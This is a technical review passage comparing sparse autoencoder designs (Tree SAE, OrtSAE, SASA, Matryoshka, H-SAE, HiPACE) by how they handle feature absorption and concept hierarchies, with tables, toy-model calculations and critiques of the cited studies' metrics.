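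The gate still allows absorption in two ways. First, it opens for any parent value above zero, so a parent latent can fire very weakly and leave most of its direction to the child. Second, it constrains only a parent's own assigned children, so a "short" latent under a different parent could still absorb the letter. The loss makes the first problem less serious because each level must reconstruct the activation without later levels, much as in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

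On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka autoencoder and less than TopK. It also reconstructed activations better than either. Its main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which may account for part of its low absorption score, as with SAEBench's early ReLU autoencoders. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, also designed for hierarchical features, had the best reconstruction in the same experiments but much more absorption than TopK.

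*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a related gate, in which a latent can fire only if two preliminary latents are both active. On Gemma-2-2B at L0 values from 8 to 64, the gate tended to lower both SAEBench absorption scores compared with TopK, while splitting stayed about the same.

### Penalties on overlapping directions

A child latent that absorbs its parent has a decoder direction closer to the parent's. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) therefore train a BatchTopK autoencoder with an added penalty for similar decoder directions. Comparing all pairs would be too slow, so at each step they randomly divide the latents into groups of 8,192 and penalise the squared cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its closest neighbour's within the group.

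OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than traditional autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. Korznikov and colleagues describe its absorption as similar to a Matryoshka autoencoder's. OrtSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK but 2% more than Matryoshka, and it needed little extra computation.

The penalty is well suited to the absorption seen in toy models. For a child latent that takes over a share $\delta$ of a perpendicular parent, the squared cosine between the two decoder directions is

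$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}.$$

The squared cosine is 0.5 for full absorption but only about 0.04 at $\delta = 0.2$, so mild partial absorption incurs little penalty. The "short" example would also incur little. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction and absorbs the letter by firing very strongly. If its overlap with the parent latent is similar, the squared cosine is about 0.014, and this overlap may not count at all if the latent has a closer neighbour.

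The penalty may also improve the score without improving the parent latent. SAEBench counts other latents' projection on the probe as absorption, and pushing those latents away from the parent's direction reduces that projection. If the parent latent still didn't fire on "short", the letter would be missing from the reconstruction, and a metric with a minimum share would record no absorption. OrtSAE reconstructs well, which suggests that this isn't happening on a large scale, but measuring the recall of the letter latents would test it more directly. True features may also overlap, in which case a uniform penalty pushes their latents too far apart.

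*C$^{2}$R* (2026) similarly argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy rare features early in training. It applies its own penalty to activations across samples instead of to decoder weights. Combining the two methods gave better results than OrtSAE alone.

### Groups of directions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces SASA, which replaces single latents with groups. In its main GPT-2 version, each group has six encoder and six decoder directions, and the autoencoder keeps the 20 groups with the strongest overall response. The groups are meant to represent features that need several dimensions, such as the months, which lie on a circle. Grouping should also weaken the incentive for absorption. If a parent and child share a group, they take up one of the 20 places whether or not both directions are in use, so silencing the parent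 doesn't free a place.

The paper compares designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, all with 24,576 decoder columns and 300 million training tokens. These are the first-letter scores in percent, averaged over three seeds:

| Design | Mean absorption, L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 | Full absorption, L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
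| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 28.1 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 19.3 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

SASA has the lowest scores at an L0 of 120 and 240, but BatchTopK is better at 60. SASA's advantage in mean absorption also depends on width. At an L0 of 120, TopK had a lower mean than SASA with 12,288 columns (13.8% versus 15.1%) and with 49,152 (13.2% versus 16.6%), although SASA had less full absorption at both widths.

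SASA's reconstructions lost 1.3% of the language model's predictive performance at an L0 of 120, compared with at most 0.4% for the other designs. Its groups were also harder to describe, scoring 83% on automated interpretability, compared with 86% to 88% for the other designs.

The first-letter test scores SASA's coordinates individually, although SASA is designed around groups of coordinates. The coordinates can be negative, and they switch on and off only as a group. "Silent" therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing for SASA as for an ordinary latent, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

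A further comparison on Mistral-7B shows a more impressive fall in mean absorption, from 66.1% to 25.9%, but this can't be attributed to the groups because the autoencoders differ in other ways. The baseline is a published autoencoder with twice as many columns, an L0 of 285 instead of 80, and a different training procedure.

#### A reversal for Matryoshka

More surprisingly, Matryoshka has the highest mean absorption in the table at every L0, although its rate on Gemma-2-2B was a tenth of BatchTopK's. Its absorption also rises with L0, contrary to the usual trend.

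GPT-2's small size may be part of the reason. Its activations have 768 dimensions, so an L0 of 240 is nearly a third of that. Bussmann and colleagues gave a similar explanation when their design did worse at high L0 on a chess model with 512 dimensions. But this explanation is much weaker at an L0 of 60, where Matryoshka already has about twice BatchTopK's mean absorption.

*Tree SAE* found less absorption in Matryoshka than in TopK autoencoders on the same language model at L0 values up to 80, so the model alone can't explain the reversal. The choice of score might reconcile the two papers' results. At an L0 of 60, Matryoshka is worse than TopK on mean absorption in the table but slightly better on full absorption. The layers and training also differed. A Matryoshka autoencoder protects a letter's latent from absorption only if that latent is at an earlier level than the word latents, and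 a letter in GPT-2 may not be important enough to be placed there.

The paper also gives its scoring thresholds. Mean absorption counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the projection. Full absorption requires a cosine of only 0.025, so a latent with a cosine of 0.05 can make a token count as fully absorbed while adding nothing to the mean. The paper describes this as the benchmark's own rule, and it would explain why some letters in the layer-19 results file, discussed earlier, had an absorption fraction lower than their full-absorption score.

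### Low scores without a good parent latent

Suppose 5% of tokens start with a certain letter, and its main latent fires strongly on 60% of all tokens, including every one that starts with the letter. The latent misses nothing, so the original absorption rate is zero, but its precision is only about 8%. A high L0 tends to produce latents like this, though one can occur at any L0. There are several other ways to get a low score, and each calls for a different check:

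| Cause of the low score | What is wrong | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| High L0 | Most latents fire too often | Precision, and scores over a range of L0 values |
| One overly broad main latent | It fires on many inputs without the concept | Precision or F1 of the main latent |
| Hedging | The latent's direction includes parts of other features | Hedging degree, or targeted probe perturbation |
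| Dead latents or a small dictionary | Too few specific latents exist to absorb anything | Number of live latents |
| Many main latents | The concept is split, and no single latent covers it | Number of main latents, and F1 of the best one |
| Missing direction lost or spread thinly | The main latents are silent, but nothing passes the metric's thresholds | Recall of the main latents, and reconstruction along the probe direction |
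| Weak firing | The main latent supplies only a little of the direction | Absorption fraction alongside the full-absorption score |

F1 detects several of these problems but can miss hedging completely. In the nested toy example, the tilted latent fires exactly when the parent is present, so its precision and recall are perfect. The error matters only when someone uses the latent's direction, for example to remove the parent concept from the model's activations, which would also remove part of the child's contribution. If the features are correlated but not nested, the tilt can also make the latent fire on the wrong inputs, which lowers precision.

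Most of these checks take little extra work. The SAEBench absorption test already reports the number of main latents and how well the best single latent classifies each letter, and explained variance and dead latents can be logged during any training run. Hedging degree takes much more computation because it requires further training of two copies of every autoencoder in the comparison.

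## Tests against known concept hierarchies

First letters are convenient for measuring absorption, but most people who use sparse autoencoders care more about hierarchies of meaning, such as sport, tennis and tennis racket. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test autoencoders on such hierarchies. In some designs, child latents fire consistently with their parents but are not clearly related to them in meaning. The first-letter test also ranks designs differently from a version that uses concepts such as weekdays and countries.

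### Scores for a hierarchy of latents

Grandien and colleagues compared six autoencoder designs on images. They trained autoencoders with about 6,100 latents on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and on image-patch activations from Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. During evaluation, every autoencoder kept its 64 strongest latents per input.

Most of these autoencoders have no built-in parents and children, so the researchers inferred them from how latents fire together. For the two image encoders, they used 500,000 images and linked two latents if one was active for at least 90% of the other's activity, weighted by strength. They then removed small isolated groups and latents with hundreds of children, and scored the remaining pairs on another 500,000 images. Four scores describe how parents and children fire:

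| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Activation implication | Share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong as the child |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, on inputs with at least one active child |
| Refinement frequency | Share of the parent's active inputs on which at least one child is also active |

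Suppose a "tennis racket" latent fires on 100 images, and a "tennis" latent fires on 95 of them and at least as strongly as the "tennis racket" latent on 38. Activation implication is 0.95, and activation dominance is $38/95 = 0.40$. *Tree SAE* calls activation implication "coverage", and it can be high even when the parent and child have unrelated meanings.

Grandien and colleagues therefore also score the meaning of latents. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. A latent for tennis rackets should have a higher score than one for sport, because pictures of rackets resemble each other more than pictures of sport do. Hierarchical abstractness is the share of parent-child pairs in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score, so random pairs would score 0.5. Another score measures how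 similar the children of one parent are to each other.

One test of the monosemanticity score used ImageNet, a collection of labelled images with a known class hierarchy, and treated class membership as a latent's activation. The more specific class had the higher score in 94% of pairs, which is good evidence that the score orders coherent concepts correctly. But a latent that fires on unrelated images also has a low score. Hierarchical abstractness therefore can't distinguish an abstract latent from a noisy one, and a meaningless parent latent would pass if its children had clear meanings.

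### Soft absorption

The 90% threshold removes most pairs with complete absorption, so Grandien and colleagues looked for a weaker effect, "soft" absorption, in the remaining pairs. Here both latents fire, but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. They use low activation dominance and low conditional correlation as signs of it.

The toy model of partial absorption predicts this pattern. Its parent latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$. If the parent feature has strength $m$ and the child feature has strength $c$, the parent latent fires at

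$$m - \delta c,$$

or at zero if that is negative. For a fixed $m$, the parent latent therefore weakens as the child gets stronger.

In real data $m$ also varies, which makes the correlation hard to interpret. (The following calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores inputs where the parent latent reaches zero.) If the two strengths vary independently by the same amount and $\delta$ is 0.78, as in the earlier toy experiment, the ordinary correlation between the two latents is

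$$\frac{-0.78}{\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}} \approx -0.62.$$

If the two features always have equal strength, the parent latent fires at $0.22c$ and the correlation is +1, with the same amount of absorption. If the strengths are independent and there is no absorption, the correlation is 0. A clearly negative correlation is therefore better evidence of soft absorption than a merely low one. But a negative correlation could have another cause in these experiments, because the researchers normalised the image embeddings before training. If this gave every embedding the same length, a larger child component would limit how large the parent component could be.

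Activation dominance has a similar weakness. Grandien and colleagues treat a latent's strength as the amount of evidence for its concept, but when decoder columns have length 1, it is also the length of the vector that the latent adds. If the encoder represents "racket" with a longer vector than "tennis", a faithful pair of latents will have low dominance. The researchers also mention an exception in which a model is more certain that it sees an egg than that the egg comes from a chicken, so they expect dominance to hold on average, not for every image.

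The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design whose pairs could be scored on CLIP. But each design also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation, so soft absorption plausibly describes part of each autoencoder. We can't tell how large that part is from the averages alone.

### Consistent firing without a meaningful hierarchy

One of the six designs has a hierarchy built in. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, proposed the H-SAE, which attaches a small autoencoder to each latent of an ordinary one. The main latents are the parents and those in the attached autoencoders are their children. A forward pass works as follows:

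1. The top level computes all parent latents and keeps the strongest 32.
2. For each active parent, the H-SAE projects the activation into a space of a few dimensions that belongs to that parent.
3. The parent's small autoencoder keeps its single strongest child.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions of the active parents and their chosen children.

The H-SAE design follows earlier work on how language models represent categories, which found that the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In an H-SAE, a child can't fire unless its parent does, so activation implication is perfect by construction. The H-SAE also chooses a child for every active parent, even when none of the parent's children fits the input.

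The results for CLIP show how far firing and meaning can diverge:

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Firing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | Strengths inconsistent, children rarely active with parents | Strong abstractness and sibling similarity |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | More consistent than TopK | Abstractness around chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | Most consistent overall among the inferred hierarchies | Clear difference between the top two levels |
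| H-SAE | 6,137 | Consistent by design, but strengths poorly correlated | Monosemanticity near chance, abstractness near zero |

One Matryoshka version, from Bussmann and colleagues, uses nested dictionaries. The other reconstructs each input several times with different numbers of active latents. A fifth design, which divides latents into fixed groups, did no better than TopK. The sixth, Matching Pursuit, produced no hierarchy on CLIP because its latents rarely met the 90% threshold.

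Plain TopK latents therefore already contain sensible groups, even though they aren't trained to form a hierarchy. Their main problem is inconsistent firing. The H-SAE has nearly the opposite problem. Its abstractness score is far below 0.5, so its children usually respond to a less coherent set of images than their parents do. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that activated one child most strongly had no discernible theme. Grandien and colleagues attribute the low score more to poor child latents than to the hierarchical structure itself.

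The poor correlation between the activation strengths of H-SAE parents and children is weaker evidence of a fault. Grandien and colleagues describe it as soft absorption, but H-SAE training does little to reward absorption. A child can be active only when its parent is, and the loss separately penalises the error left when only the parents reconstruct the input. If "dog" and "what distinguishes corgis" vary in strength independently, latents that represent them faithfully would also be poorly correlated.

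#### Hierarchies selected by co-activation

The threshold excludes pairs with complete absorption, so the inferred hierarchies can't show how common complete absorption is. For the same reason, a high activation implication score mainly reflects how the researchers selected the pairs. A design with many absorbed parents might simply have a smaller hierarchy.

Grandien and colleagues found that the comparison between designs stayed largely the same when they varied the threshold. They also linked latents by masked cosine similarity, which compares patterns of activation strength. With this method, Matching Pursuit produced a hierarchy of about 500 latents on CLIP. The parents were active on only 12% of their children's inputs, but when both were active, the parent was at least as strong 94% of the time. The abstractness score was 0.03, so high dominance doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy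 either.

Selection also affects the comparison with the H-SAE, because the TopK hierarchy contains only the one-third of its latents that passed the filters, while the H-SAE hierarchy contains all of its latents. Filtering the H-SAE pairs in the same way might raise their average meaning score, but it would have to remove a great many pairs to raise abstractness from near zero to above 0.5.

Some of the inferred groups are meaningful but aren't categories a person would choose. One CLIP autoencoder put swimming pools and billiard tables under a single "pool" latent, presumably because CLIP learns from images paired with text. Another group contained both angels and birds. These latents may accurately describe how CLIP organises concepts, even though the things they group are not of the same kind.

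#### The designers' own evidence

Muchane and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about the H-SAE. They trained it on 1 billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia text in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, had less first-letter absorption, and shared more latents across translations of the same sentence. On the last token of an English sentence and its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 strongest latents (eight per sentence) were not shared, compared with 9.8 for the TopK autoencoder.

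Muchane and colleagues' evidence that the hierarchy is semantic consists of examples. A "marriage" latent has children for divorce and engagement, and an "airports" latent has children for American airports and airport size. A "Bay Area" latent has a child for Stanford, which is a place in the region, not a kind of it. They say that hierarchical semantics are clearly emerging, and they published hundreds of visualisations. But they showed only cases where the child latent was strongly active, and they did not score how often a child is related to its parent. They acknowledge that some latents remained hard to interpret.

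These examples are compatible with the poor averages on images. The language version had thousands of parent latents, while Grandien and colleagues' version had 361, and text may suit the design better. In a test on Gemma's output vocabulary, Muchane and colleagues found that child latents were usually only weakly active, but strongly active when relevant. Someone who looks only at the strong cases could see a good hierarchy even if most child activations mean little. This can't fully explain the image results, because even the images that activated some child latents most strongly were incoherent. Scoring a random sample of parent-child pairs from the language version would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

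### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, tries to predict when absorption will occur. Its theory concerns a family of concepts such as apples, bananas and pears, with "fruit" as the parent. Let $v$ be the direction that all the children share and $r_i$ the direction specific to child $i$, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Child $i$ has the vector

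$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ from one another. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their vectors, so it contains $kv$ and $k$ child-specific parts.

The theory compares two ways to encode this activation, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for every active latent:

| Code | Reconstruction error | Sparsity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
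| One latent for each active child | 0 | $\lambda k$ | $\lambda k$ |
| One shared parent latent | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda$ | $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$ |

The parent latent alone can reproduce $kv$ but loses all the child-specific parts, which gives the error of $\alpha^2 k$. It is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For example, if three children are present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.375. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 with the child latents and 1.05 with the parent latent. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.50 with the child latents and 1.25 with the parent latent. Zhang and colleagues call the second outcome, in which the parent latent gives the lower loss, absorption.

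#### Nearly the reverse of the original meaning

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for cases where the parent latent replaces the children, whereas Chanin and colleagues used it for parents that "get 'absorbed' into their children features". These meanings are nearly opposite. The vector $v + \alpha r_i$ contains both the parent's direction and the child's own, as does the decoder of a fully absorbing child latent in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. *HiPACE* treats an autoencoder that uses one such latent per fruit and never fires a "fruit" latent as the alternative to absorption, but this case resembles absorption in the original sense.

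The two theories also apply to different inputs. With $k = 1$, using the parent latent gives a loss of $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ and using the child latent gives a loss of only $\lambda$, so the collapse described in *HiPACE* never lowers the loss, however large the penalty. The first-letter test uses one word at a time, and the original form of absorption can occur with only one child.

The distinction between structure and irregular firing, mentioned earlier, is part of a list of three senses that Zhang and colleagues give:

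| Sense | Question |
|---|---|
| Structural | Does the dictionary contain a latent aligned with the parent? |
| Per-sample firing | Does a child latent fire when children are present? |
| Subset skipping | Does a latent fire on all members of its concept, or skip some? |

Their theorem concerns only the structural sense, and they assign the original metric to subset skipping. The distinction is useful, but the structural question is too broad, because even an ideal autoencoder with a "fruit" latent and a latent for each fruit would contain a latent aligned with the parent. Their description of subset skipping also refers to a child latent, whereas the original metric measures gaps in the parent latent.

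Because of these differences, evidence for the threshold in *HiPACE* can't validate the original absorption rate or the SAEBench score.

#### The WordNet test

In all 30 settings with artificial data, the threshold was within about 5% of the point where the parent code became more efficient. That check calculated the efficiency of the two codes directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the parts specific to each child.

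Zhang and colleagues tested public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M on families from WordNet, a database that records which English nouns are kinds of which. For each family, they measured how closely decoder directions matched a parent direction estimated from the activations, then subtracted the average match for the children to get a gap. The theory predicts that families with a lower threshold have a larger gap.

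This measure was developed on 50 families, then applied unchanged to new ones. The partial correlation with the predicted threshold, controlling for family size, was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). When the real children were replaced with children from other families, none of the 500 random regroupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer ($p = 0.002$). The effect therefore depends on the real families, not just on family size.

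Fixing the measure before testing it on new families is a strength, but the two layers use different measures. At layer 6, the parent direction is the family's average activation. At layer 11, it is the first principal component after centring, which is the direction of greatest variation once an average has been subtracted. If that average was the family's own, this direction describes how the family's members differ most rather than what they share. The simple average failed the random-family test at layer 11 ($p = 0.108$), and nothing in the theory justifies changing measures between layers.

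The correlations also test only part of the formula, mainly $\alpha^2$. Zhang and colleagues don't know how many children are active in real text, so they use family size for $k$. Controlling for family size then removes most of the effect of $k/(k-1)$. Any theory in which similar children are more likely to share a latent would predict the same ordering. Part of the effect could also come from the activations themselves, since a tight family has a well-defined average direction and small differences between its members. Running the analysis on an autoencoder with a random decoder would test this, whereas random regrouping changes only the families and keeps the same dictionary.

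Intervening on the model's activations didn't separate parents from children either. Adding the parent direction raised the parent category's score by 0.052 logits, and so did adding the child direction. Adding random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child directions are therefore relevant to the category, but this result doesn't show that a latent represents the parent alone.

#### The failed preregistered endpoint

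Before developing the WordNet measure, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test of which latents fire. They ran the autoencoder on one family member at a time and recorded the strongest latent. If the same latent was strongest for most members, they counted the family as heavily absorbed. They predicted that absorption would correlate with the threshold at −0.6 or lower, but found a correlation of +0.41.

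The researchers trace the positive correlation mainly to family size. If each member has its own winning latent, the most common winner accounts for a quarter of a family of four but only a tenth of a family of ten. The formula also gives smaller families higher thresholds. When they subtracted this baseline, the correlations fell to nearly zero. A replication on the larger Pythia-410M also failed, with a correlation of +0.49.

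The failure is only weak evidence against the theorem, because each prompt contained one child, and the theorem predicts no collapse for $k = 1$. But it does limit what *HiPACE* supports, because the paper's positive results concern decoder directions, while the test of firing, which is closer to what an absorption metric measures, found no sign of the predicted relation. Zhang and colleagues report the failed test in full and describe transfer to real models as an open question under a corrected measure.

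#### Its account of feature hedging

*HiPACE* also argues that feature hedging can't explain its results. It describes hedging as a mismatch between the direction a latent reads and the direction it writes, and the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents have a median cosine of 0.94. But according to *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption makes them differ.

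The toy models make the mistake clear. A hedging latent tilted 13° towards the child in both encoder and decoder has an encoder-decoder cosine of 1. A parent latent with absorption has encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, so its cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

which is 0.71 for complete absorption. A cosine of 0.94 would correspond to a $\delta$ of about 0.36 in this simple case. The measurement is therefore evidence against strong absorption in the original sense, if these latents represent parents, but it says almost nothing about hedging. *HiPACE* similarly links the original kind of absorption to "$L_1$ hedging dynamics", which confuses two faults with different causes.

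### The absorption test on concept families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closest to repeating the original kind of test on meaning. It applies projection-based scores to ten families, including weekdays, months, countries, colours and animals, each with 4 to 16 members. The activations come from layer 7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary text. A probe learns to distinguish a family's members from other tokens, and the scoring then follows the first-letter test, with the same thresholds. The average scores, in percent, for autoencoders with 24,576 decoder columns were:

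| Design | Letters, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 60 | Families, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 11.3 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

At an L0 of 120, Matryoshka has the highest absorption on letters but the lowest of the three ordinary designs on families. This is some of the clearest evidence that a ranking based on spelling may not hold for other concepts. The exact order on families is uncertain, though, because the TopK score at that L0 had a standard deviation of 18 points over three seeds, and Matryoshka had the highest family absorption of all at an L0 of 240 with half as many columns.

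Absorption on families also rises with L0 for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and SASA, as it does on letters in the same autoencoders.

#### Scoring whole groups

SASA's advantage on families comes partly from how the test defines a unit. The family test scores all six directions of a SASA group as one unit but scores the latents of other autoencoders individually. If one direction in a group responds to Monday and another to Tuesday, the group can still represent weekdays without absorption. Two ordinary latents that divide the weekdays the same way might count as a main latent and an absorbing one.

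Reducing the group width from six to two raised SASA's family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%. On letters, where the test scores each SASA coordinate individually, the same change raised absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Wide groups are therefore important for the family result, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the scoring, because narrower groups also change what the autoencoder learns. One could separate the two effects by combining related latents from an ordinary autoencoder into groups of six and scoring those groups.

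A second test gives all designs the same budget by selecting one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents for each family, then trains a classifier on them to identify which member is present. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary design. With up to 24 columns, the gap narrowed, with SASA at 94.8% and BatchTopK at 86.7%. SASA groups evidently keep information about related concepts together, which is useful whether or not they have less absorption.

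#### Whether a parent exists

The family test divides the examples of each member between training and testing, so a probe for months could succeed by recognising twelve separate words, even if the model has no general direction for months. The first-letter test mostly avoids this problem because a probe for S must classify words it did not see in training, and therefore has to learn something that words beginning with S share.

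This can produce a positive absorption score even when no parent feature exists. Suppose a family has 16 equally common members with perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder has a perfect latent for each. (This example is not in the paper.) The probe would point along the sum of the 16 directions, with a cosine of 0.25 to each. Each member's latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, so the selection of main latents would keep adding them until it reached ten, if the family test keeps that limit from the first-letter procedure. The other six latents would count as absorbing, and the absorption score would be $6/16 = 37.5\%$, although every latent is correct.

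Real families probably share some direction, and those with ten or fewer members would avoid the problem in this simple case. Ambiguous words could add further errors if the labels come from matching words, since "fall" would count as a season in "prices fall". A stricter test would train the probe on some members of a family, such as ten of the months, and test it on the rest. Only families whose probes passed would give good evidence of a parent feature that a latent could fail to detect.
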